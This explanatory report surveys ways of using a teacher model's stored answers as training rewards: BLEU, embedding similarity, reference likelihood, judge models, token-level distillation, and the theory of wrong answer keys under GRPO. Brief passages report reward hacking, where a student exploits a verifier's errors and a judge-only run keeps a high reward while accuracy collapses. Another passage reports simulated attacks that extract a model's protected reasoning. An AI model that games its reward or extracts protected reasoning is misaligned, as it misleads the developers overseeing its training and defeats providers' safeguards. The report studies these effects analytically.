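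Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each. The factor BP lowers the score if the output (length $c$) is shorter than the reference (length $r$). If there are several references, a sequence counts when it occurs in any of them.

This time, the teacher's reference for the question about multiples of 2 and 5 is correct: "Sixty of the hundred numbers qualify, so the probability is 3/5." One student output is also correct: "Since sixty of the hundred numbers work, the chance is 0.6." Another is wrong because it counts the overlap twice: "Seventy of the hundred numbers qualify, so the probability is 7/10." All three sentences have eleven words, counting each number as a word, so BP is 1. The table ignores capitals and punctuation.

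| Sequences shared with the reference | Correct answer, other words | Wrong answer, similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Two words | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Three words | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Four words | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The wrong answer scores twice as high. If these two outputs made up a GRPO group, the wrong one would have an advantage of +1 and the right one −1, and training would reinforce a mistake the teacher never made. An equivalence check on the final answers would have ranked them correctly.

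BLEU does better on real chat answers, where a bad response usually differs from a good one in more than a number. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and measured how often BLEU agreed with the user's preference. With references from five models, it agreed 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1 per cent for always picking the longer answer. With references from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9 per cent. The strength of the teacher was not the only factor, since a single reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 69.5 per cent and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72. Chang and colleagues suspect that length explains the gap, because Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison and Claude's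 were 1.6 times as long. Agreement was poor in mathematics, where equivalent expressions can share few words.

For training, they drew 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained student's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO with eight outputs per prompt and compared BLEU with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with SFT on the same prompts. The table gives averages over four chat benchmarks, all scored by GPT-4.1-mini.

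| Student | Before | SFT | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score only to 35.3, so the gain from BLEU came from the references. Computing BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than running the reward model. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of outputs by two of the paper's co-authors, one rated the BLEU-trained model as good as or better than the reward-model-trained one in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 52.5 per cent.

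People wrote 45.2 per cent of the references in the pool of 50,000, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. In separate runs, Chang and colleagues took all the references from a single model. Training with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o4-mini worked best and matched training with the reward model.

The BLEU-trained Qwen model also made better-supported factual claims. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, an automatic tool that assesses the individual claims in a long answer. The model scored higher than both the SFT and reward-model-trained models on questions from LongFact and AskHistorians, and matched the reward-model-trained model on FreshQA. A reference full of correct names and dates would explain this, because an output can match those sequences only by stating the same facts. VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question, so a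 factually sound answer to a different question could still score well.

Not every new stylistic habit in a student comes from its teacher. The BLEU-trained Qwen models opened 27.1 per cent (7B) and 51.6 per cent (3B) of their responses with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1 per cent of the references. The models trained with the reward model tended to open with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's pretraining.

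### How BLEU compares with a stronger recipe

A later comparison was far less favourable to BLEU. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the released BLEUBERI models against their own, trained from the same base models with a reward model. Across three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark, their Llama model averaged 24.0 and the BLEU-trained one 11.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 35.3 and 19.7.

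The reward is only one of several differences between these models. Bhaskar and colleagues' models reason at length before answering. Their Llama model without reasoning averages 19.3, which cuts the lead over BLEU to between seven and eight points. They also allowed outputs of up to 4,096 tokens during training, compared with 512 for Chang and colleagues, and used varied requests from real users. Prompts matter a great deal here, since replacing those requests with a random sample of the Tülu 3 data in another of their experiments lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 25.5.

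Chang and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because it changed only the reward, and it used the same reward model as Bhaskar and colleagues. But its short outputs and small set of writing prompts may have limited what any reward could achieve. BLEU can evidently replace a reward model in a modest training run, but nobody has yet shown that it performs as well when the rest of the training setup improves.

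### Matching the meaning

BLEU gives no credit for a synonym. *RLSR* compares meanings instead, with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(y)$ is the list for the output and $E(\tilde{y})$ the list for the stored answer, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r(y, \tilde{y}) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(\tilde{y})}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(\tilde{y})\rVert}$$

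The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers, at Inflection AI, took 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY. They trained three base models on the same examples by SFT and, separately, by reinforcement learning with eight outputs per prompt. As a precaution, they penalized outputs that repeated long passages. The table shows results with the smaller of their two embedding models, which has 33 million parameters and processes only the first 512 tokens of a text. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length.

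| Student and dataset | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, RLSR | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 58.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-7B, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 64.3 | 67.2 |

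Rewarding similarity to the reference answers beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them in four of six AlpacaEval comparisons. On a wider set of 18 benchmarks, it beat SFT on 12 to 16 for the two smaller students, and on 13 and 9 in the largest student's two comparisons. Those last two counts rose to 15 and 12 with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.

Part of RLSR's lead over SFT comes from doing less damage to the student's existing abilities. SFT on TULU lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.4 to 57.0, while RLSR left it at 65.0. On the same dataset, SFT lowered Qwen-7B's GSM8K score from 81.5 to 73.5, while RLSR raised it slightly, to 83.2. Training a student to copy every word of a stored answer can apparently overwrite abilities it already has, and rewarding its own outputs for having a similar meaning does less damage.

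RLSR is weak on IFEval, which tests explicit constraints. Llama scored 18.0 before any training and barely improved under RLSR, while SFT on TULU raised its score to 58.4. A likely reason is that an answer can mean almost the same as the reference and still break a word limit or ignore an instruction to avoid commas. The Qwen models started with much higher scores and were less affected. On TULU, running SFT first and then RLSR combined the strengths of both methods for Llama, which scored 62.7 on IFEval and 10.8 on AlpacaEval. The comparison uses the same examples for both methods but not the same amount of compute, since RLSR has to generate and score eight outputs for every stored answer, while SFT trains on the answer directly.

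### Making the reference likely

Zhou and colleagues found a way to reward the student's reasoning without comparing two texts at all. The student writes its reasoning, $z$, and stops before giving a final answer. The training program puts the reference in the answer's place and computes how probable the student would have found it:

$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, z)$$

This reward is the average of what exact matching would have paid. Suppose that after a certain piece of reasoning the student writes the reference 30 per cent of the time. Exact matching gives 1 in about three attempts out of ten and 0 in the rest, and the probability gives 0.3 every time. For any distribution of reasoning,

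$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde{y}\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde{y}\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x, z)\big]$$

where $a$ is the student's final answer. The training goal is unchanged, but the luck involved in drawing one particular answer disappears. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates vary no more than those from exact matching, and usually such updates make for faster learning.

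The update has two parts:

$$r(z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x, z)\big]$$

The first part makes the reasoning more probable, and the second trains the student to write the reference after it, much as SFT would. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, gave the second part full weight regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues object that if a student reasons its way to 7 apples when the reference is 6, full weight teaches it to write 6 after an argument for 7. Multiplying the second part by $r(z)$ keeps this effect small, since 6 is improbable after such an argument.

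The student learns nothing from an ordinary answer key when none of its outputs match. The second part also removes this limit. If the student gives a reference a probability of 2 per cent, that reference still produces a small update, whether it is right or wrong, even if the student never writes it.

The experiments used about 61,000 questions from many subjects, with Qwen3 base models of three sizes as students. The comparison runs used a separate model to check whether the student's answer was equivalent to the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 59.8 to 67.2 with the probability reward and to 65.9 with the model verifier. The smaller students scored nearly the same with either reward. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 63.5 with the probability reward and 63.0 with the verifier, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached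 46.9 and 47.0. A student trained without the mathematics questions still improved on mathematics tests.

The proof assumes that only one string is correct. In the counting problem, sound reasoning in decimals might leave the student 90 per cent likely to write 0.6 and 5 per cent likely to write the reference, 3/5, for a reward of 0.05. Muddled reasoning that leaves it equally likely to write 3/5 or 7/10 could earn 0.5. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, the smallest student improved slightly, so the problem seems real but modest for answers of this kind. They kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, so their results don't show that the probability of a long reference, which is a product of hundreds of factors, would work as a reward for essays or advice.

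### Asking a judge

The model verifier in those comparison runs is a judge that sees the reference. It has 1.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether two answers are equivalent. If $J$ is 1 for "equivalent" and 0 otherwise, a correctly formatted output earns

$$r = J\big(x, a(y), \tilde{y}\big) - 0.05\,\min\big(10,\ \big|\,|\tilde{y}| - |a(y)|\,\big|\big)$$

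where $|\cdot|$ is the length of an answer. Even with a judge to recognise a paraphrase, the formula favours resemblance, because a correct answer much longer than the reference loses half its reward. Such a verifier can also make mistakes of its own, which the student may learn to exploit.

Shen and colleagues took the reference away. Their judge reads the question and the student's whole solution, and has to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The reward comes from the probabilities of those two words:

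$$r = \sigma(u)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\sigma(u)\ge \alpha\}, \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ sets low scores to zero, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With $\tau = 1$ and probabilities of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", $\sigma(u)$ is 0.75. Scoring is quick because the judge produces only one token. The questions need no labels.

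Before training, Shen and colleagues tested how often judges scored a correct solution above an incorrect one on 78 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Gemma3-12B did so 84.6 per cent of the time with the yes-or-no method, and 96.2 per cent when it saw a reference solution and gave marks out of ten. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved, from 94.9 to 95.0 per cent. A reference apparently helps most when the judge would struggle to solve the problem alone.

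Their best-known comparison is between training with a judge and training with true labels. They trained Galactica-125M on about 385,500 arithmetic questions generated by GPT-4, with Qwen3-8B as the judge and no answer key. The model reached 33.13 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 30.48 per cent when trained on the original 7,356 problems with true labels. Two further runs used the generated questions with model-written answers as keys.

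| Training questions | Source of the reward | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7,356 from GSM8K | True labels | 30.48 |
| 385,500 generated | Qwen3-8B as judge | 33.13 |
| 385,500 generated | Qwen3-8B's answers, written without reasoning, as keys | 28.89 |
| 385,500 generated | GPT-4's answers as keys | 36.01 |

The first two rows differ in both the reward and the questions. The judged run's lead of 2.65 points shows that a developer with plenty of questions and no labels can do at least as well as one with a few thousand labels. But the judged run had more than fifty times as many problems, so its lead can't establish that a judge's score is a better signal than a true label. The last three rows share their questions, and there GPT-4's stored answers beat the judge by almost three points, even though some of those answers are wrong. But GPT-4 and Qwen3-8B are different teachers, so this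 doesn't settle whether stored answers are better than live judging.

The competition problems allow a cleaner test because the questions are the same in both runs. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, once with the official answers and once with Qwen3.5-9B as judge. The student trained with the judge still did better, scoring 12.0, 16.9 and 12.7 per cent on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests, against 10.7, 15.1 and 11.0 with the official answers. A plausible reason is that the judge assesses the reasoning and gives graded scores, while the answer key only marks answers right or wrong. But each contest has 30 problems, so the lead is about half a problem per contest. The judge and student also belong to the same model family, and judges can favour related models.

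When a student trained on a judge's score alone, the reward sometimes stayed high while the student's real accuracy collapsed. This happened to CodeGen-350M, another small student, when its only reward on the generated questions came from the judge. When half the weight went to true labels for a smaller set of problems, from a test called SVAMP, training stayed stable and the student reached 41.8 per cent on that test. True labels also helped on AIME, where they carried only a tenth of the weight. After Shen and colleagues added 14,110 unlabelled problems, training with the judge alone gave 15.5 per cent on the 2024 contest, and training with both the judge and the official answers to the older problems gave 16.7 per cent.

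### Grading every token

The rewards described so far give one score to a whole output or to its reasoning. On-policy distillation, which Lu (2025) describes for the company Thinking Machines in *On-Policy Distillation*, scores every token. The student writes a solution, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token at that point. The usual score is $\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's. The score is negative when the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does, and its average over the student's outputs is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Lu points out that an ordinary 0-or-1 reward shows that a solution failed but not where, and that under SFT the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so it never learns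 to recover from its own mistakes. Scoring the student's own tokens addresses both problems. It also uses the teacher's confidence, which a written answer leaves out, but the developer must run the teacher on every new output and have access to its probabilities. The score still measures agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher usually omits the overlap in counting problems, a student that correctly writes "subtract the ten" receives its lowest scores at that step.

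## Whether the signal is really free

A developer has to generate a stored answer at most once and can then use it to score any number of outputs, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher to score every token of each new output. The argument that stored answers are an inexpensive signal assumes that they already exist or are inexpensive to generate, that comparing an output with a stored answer takes less work than judging its quality, and that the teacher is right more often than the student.

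### The cost of answers and labels

Reusing answers from an earlier project takes no extra compute. Generating new ones takes compute mostly in proportion to the size of the model that writes them. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 3-billion-parameter model does about a twenty-fourth of the work of a 72-billion-parameter model on a text of the same length. When Geng and colleagues had small models write the preference data for Tülu 3's prompts, generating the data took about 6 per cent as much arithmetic as it had originally.

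Labels are a separate expense. Tülu 3's developers spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o's scores, or roughly 4 cents for each of the 271,000 prompts. Labelling the pairs by model size avoids that expense without making the student worse.

Human labelers would probably cost much more than GPT-4o. If someone earning $15 an hour needs two minutes to compare two answers, each label costs 50 cents, and 271,000 labels cost $135,500, more than 13 times GPT-4o's bill. Checking a proof or a medical claim would take more time and require higher pay. On these assumptions, most of the saving comes from replacing people with a judge model, and replacing the judge with a size rule saves comparatively little.

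### The cost of a comparison

In reinforcement learning, a student may write many outputs for each prompt, and all of them can share one stored answer. Let $c_a$ be the cost of the answer, $c_m$ the cost of comparing one output with it, $c_j$ the cost of judging one output without it, and $k$ the number of outputs per prompt over the whole run. The stored answer is cheaper when

$$\frac{c_a}{k} + c_m < c_j$$

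*DeepSeekMath* samples 64 outputs per question, which spreads the cost of each answer over 64 scores. If judging an output cost one cent, a single pass over 271,000 prompts with eight outputs each would cost $21,680. A short program that checks final answers against a key can score the outputs for almost nothing.

The advantage shrinks as the comparison becomes looser. BLEU takes little more computation than an exact match, but an equivalence check may need a model with more than a billion parameters. A judge given a reference alongside the output has more text to process than one given only the output, so $c_m$ can exceed $c_j$, although the score is more accurate.

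A judge can process more tokens to label a pair of answers than a teacher does to write a new one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model has to read both answers to compare them. Their experiments capped prompts at 256 tokens, and a prompt and its answer together at 512. At those limits, a teacher processes 512 tokens to write an answer, while a judge reads at least 768 to compare two, plus its instructions. The judge may still cost less, because commercial providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Neither calculation applies to pairs labelled by a size rule, since no judge reads them.

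### Whether the teacher is right more often

A teacher can be more accurate than the student overall and still contradict it on many questions the student gets right. Suppose each model gives one answer per question. Let $t$ be the share of questions the teacher gets right, $s$ the share the student gets right, and $b$ the share both get right. The teacher's answer corrects the student on $t-b$ of the questions and contradicts a right answer on $s-b$. The difference between these shares is $t-s$ for any $b$.

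When the teacher answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and the student 70 per cent, corrections outnumber harmful contradictions by 10 in every hundred questions. If the two models mostly fail on the same questions, so that $b$ is 68 per cent, there are 12 corrections and 2 contradictions. If their mistakes are independent, $b$ is 56 per cent, and there are 24 corrections and 14 contradictions. Once the student also reaches 80 per cent, the two numbers are equal. An answer key that was worth using at the start of training may therefore need replacing later, at a further cost.

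Averages over many benchmarks hide a similar problem. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to make Geng and colleagues' best dataset scored about the same as the Tülu student on average. But it scored only 31.5 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, while the student scored 61.2. On PopQA, which tests often obscure facts, it scored 15.7 and the student 29.6. On such questions, an answer key written by the Qwen model would be less reliable than the student answers it was meant to correct.

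When the same model supplied preference pairs, the student's scores on these two tests rose slightly. Training on pairs assumes only that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one more often than not. The teacher needs to be better than the student mainly when the student copies the teacher's answers or is rewarded for matching them.

### Copying the answers instead

Even if all three premises hold, a developer who has the teacher's answers could train the student to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no rejected answers, judge or new outputs from the student. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested whether a strong model is more useful for writing answers or for judging them.

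The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used these to train base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways. One group of student models learned to copy a teacher model's answers to all the prompts. The other learned to copy its answers to 10 per cent of them, then trained with DPO on the remaining 90 per cent. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and GPT-4 or Claude chose the better one. The researchers measured success on AlpacaEval by the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the student's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

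When the teacher was GPT-3.5, which wrote ShareGPT's original answers, training on a stronger model's preferences raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points in some cases. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's preferences. But with every base model, students that only copied GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the pairs, the judging stage added little or nothing, and the results with Claude were similar. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from the judge being a stronger model than the teacher. This also counts against the premise that the answers already exist, because the existing ones were out of date and the remedy was to generate new ones.

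The test should have favoured the students trained on preferences, because the same model, with the same instructions, labelled their training pairs and scored their final answers. That makes the success of copying more impressive. However, AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether either method passes on factual errors. It also didn't test answer keys, or pairs in which the teacher's answer wins automatically.

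Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible explanation with an artificial problem that has 100 possible actions, ranked by quality. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. A model that copied 500,000 of the teacher's choices got a higher average reward than one trained on preferences between 500,000 pairs of the student's choices, because those pairs contained no high-quality choices to reinforce. This can't fully explain the experiments with language models, where one answer in every pair came from the teacher. But it does suggest, as the paper says, that feedback might work better than copying only if the student sometimes produces answers better than the teacher's typical ones.

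Later experiments show that a student can learn things from comparisons that it doesn't learn from copying. SPIN, RLSR and delta learning all improved students in cases where SFT on the same answers helped less or did harm. Training on comparisons can lower the probability of a particular mistake, while SFT only raises the probability of the teacher's text.

The students' starting points help reconcile the two sets of results. Sharma and colleagues began with base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the students had a lot to learn from a strong teacher's answers. The SPIN and Tülu students had already been through SFT. Geng and colleagues note that the Tülu student had already learned from human-written answers and GPT-4o's, which may have reduced the benefit of more copying. A sensible developer would therefore train the student to copy good answers first and switch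 to comparison when copying stops helping. The second stage takes extra compute whenever the student has to write new outputs, even if the teacher's answers are free.

One of Sharma and colleagues' side experiments supports reusing data. They trained each of two students on preference pairs containing the other's answers. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent with its own pairs and 68.5 per cent with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0 per cent with its own and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's. The base model mattered far more than whose answers were in the pairs, so a developer can probably use one set of pairs for several students without losing much.

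### Costs that the word "free" leaves out

Someone still has to check whether the answers are right. If each check takes two minutes and checkers earn $15 an hour, as in the earlier illustration, checking all 271,000 answers takes about 9,000 hours and costs $135,500, which is everything the developer saved by not hiring people to label the pairs. Checking a random sample of 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the sample will usually estimate that rate to within two percentage points, but nearly all of the roughly 27,000 wrong answers will remain in the dataset.

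Even when a company can easily afford a stronger model's answers, it may need permission to train on them. The AI industry calls training one model on another's outputs distillation, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cost-effective way to transfer skills. The practice is not in itself illegal, but providers' terms limit it. According to a Reuters review of November 2026, which appeared as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. Several of Sharma's co-authors worked at Toyota Research Institute, and their paper states that the GPT-4 and Claude answers were used only for scientific evaluation and that the institute uses no data from OpenAI or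 Anthropic internally.

Many developers use such answers anyway. Reuters reporters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use in China. A former Alibaba engineer told them that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query many times, which is the same saving as spreading $c_a$ over $k$ outputs. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

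The documents show that the practice is established, but not how widespread it is. Reuters did not survey companies, so its review can't establish what share of them use American models' output, as News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) points out. Sources in the review disagree about how much large-scale distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official calls it the main reason, while two people who know how Chinese developers work call it one factor among several. China's commerce ministry, for its part, says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

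Providers now work hard to stop unauthorised distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes defences ranging from changes in model training to detection and enforcement. The company said it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, as reported in webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover simulated attacks and action against accounts, so they don't show how many answers still reach other developers' training sets.

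These defences affect some uses of a teacher's answers more than others. OpenAI found that students trained by SFT on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than students trained on summaries of it, and kept that advantage after further reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective. Using the teacher's answers as an answer key requires only the final answers, which ordinary customers still see, although the terms of use apply to those too. A provider can also close the developer's account, but the developer keeps the answers it has already stored.

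A developer can avoid the risk of losing access by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines, as Olmo 3's developers could with Qwen3 32B. But a closed model may still have influenced the teacher's answers. Reuters found a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. A student that learns from a model trained this way can inherit the closed model's mistakes, even though the student's developer never chose that model as a teacher.

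## What theory predicts about inherited errors

Under GRPO, a wrong answer key can reinforce only mistakes the student already sometimes makes. Suppose the key to a counting problem is the teacher's mistaken 7/10, and the student writes eight solutions. Two end in 7/10, four in the correct 3/5 and two in other wrong answers. The two that match the key get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each match then has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other solutions, including the correct ones, has −0.58. The update therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's wrong answer, even though the student gave the correct answer twice as often.

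### Active and inactive labels

If none of the eight solutions ends in 7/10, every reward is zero and the question has no effect on the student. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls a wrong label *inactive* if the student has no chance of producing it, and training on such a label wastes computation. A wrong label is *active* if the student has some chance of producing it, and training can then reward the student for the wrong answer.

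In practice the difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any short answer some probability. If the student produces the label's answer with probability $m$, a group of $G$ outputs contains at least one match with probability $1-(1-m)^G$. When $m$ is 1 per cent, 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a match, as do 47 per cent of groups of 64. Larger groups are therefore more likely to include the rare mistakes that student and teacher share.

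A student can still learn from a reference that contains an error if the reward gives partial credit, as Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) show in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*. Their student transcribes speech and is scored against another model's transcripts. The reward is one minus the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that differ from the reference. Suppose the teacher got one word wrong and none of the student's attempts repeats the mistake. Every attempt loses the same amount at that word, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the loss. The rest of the transcript still determines which attempts have positive advantages. With an all-or-nothing comparison, the student would have learned nothing, because no attempt would have matched the reference.

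When the student repeats one of the teacher's wrong words, GRPO reinforces it. But if the student is unlikely to repeat the word, the push towards it is proportionally small, whereas SFT pushes towards every word of the reference regardless. Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". In their tests, SFT students copied nearly all of the teacher's wrong words, while GRPO students copied between 27 and 68 per cent, depending on how many errors the transcript contained. This protection works even if the student is inaccurate, as long as its mistakes differ from the teacher's.

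Correct keys on other problems can also outweigh an active wrong label early in training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* proves this for a student that writes enough outputs per problem, under three further conditions. The student must start out more likely to give the right answer than the label's. Learning from correctly labelled problems must also make right answers to mislabelled ones more likely, with an average strength $\gamma$. Finally, the share of wrong labels must stay below

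$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. If those sizes are equal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The first condition fails when the student already favours the teacher's mistake, so the theorem gives no protection against misconceptions the two models share.

### Random errors and the factor J

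Much of the theory of imperfect rewards concerns random errors, under which a right output earns a reward with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$, whatever the question. The difference between these probabilities is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. To see how it enters GRPO, let $u$ be the share of a group's outputs that are right. The expected mean reward is $\rho^+ + Ju$. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of output gives

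$$\text{right: } (\rho^+ + J) - (\rho^+ + Ju) = J(1-u), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Ju) = -Ju$$

With a perfect verifier, the two results would be $1-u$ and $-u$. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by $J$, which shrinks it without changing its direction as long as $J$ is positive. A verifier that rewards 10 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 per cent of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7.

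GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\mathrm{sd}$, which makes the slowdown uneven. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\mathrm{sd}$. The verifier in the example reduces this gap from 2.0 to 1.4 when half of the student's outputs are right, and from 10.1 to 1.7 when 99 per cent are right. A perfect verifier gives a nearly perfect student almost identical rewards, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the rewards varied, which removes most of that magnification.

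Rad and colleagues then follow the share of wrong outputs, $w$, through training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\mathrm{sd}}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. While the student produces both correct and wrong outputs, every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, the student's mistakes eventually disappear, however noisy the rewards. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong outputs eventually replace correct ones. Late in training, the share of wrong outputs falls as $1/t^2$ when the verifier has no false negatives and as $1/t$ when it has some. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a hundredth therefore takes about a hundred times as long with false negatives, compared with ten times as long without them.

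The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training time and no KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi point out that, with this penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong outputs that depends on $J$.

### Why a teacher's mistakes are not random

A wrong answer key causes errors only on the questions it mislabels. On a mislabelled question, the verifier rejects every right answer, so $\rho^-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-\rho^+$. In the group of eight, two of the four wrong outputs earned a reward, so $\rho^+$ is 0.5 and $J$ is −0.5. $J$ is zero for an inactive label, which rewards no wrong outputs, and always negative for an active one.

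Averaging over the dataset obscures this. Suppose a tenth of the keys are wrong in the same way, and half of the student's outputs on every question are right. Averaged across the dataset, $\rho^-$ is 0.1, $\rho^+$ is 0.05 and $J$ is 0.85. But $J$ is 1 on nine-tenths of the questions and −0.5 on the rest, where training pushes the student away from the right answer. If the errors were random with the same average rates, the student would learn a little more slowly but still end up solving every question.

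Researchers have proposed corrections that adjust the rewards or updates for known error rates. Zhu and Kang object that these methods assume errors occur independently and at rates the developer can estimate accurately, whereas wrong annotations depend on the question and are hard to predict. A correction based on error rates for the whole dataset cannot identify which questions have the wrong answer key.

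Mistakes that follow a pattern are even harder to analyse. An isolated slip by the teacher may teach the student one wrong answer, but if the teacher forgets to subtract the overlap in every counting problem, the student is rewarded for leaving out that step each time and can learn this as a method. The positive influence between problems that protects against scattered wrong labels would then reinforce the teacher's error, because each mislabelled problem makes the same faulty step more likely on the others.

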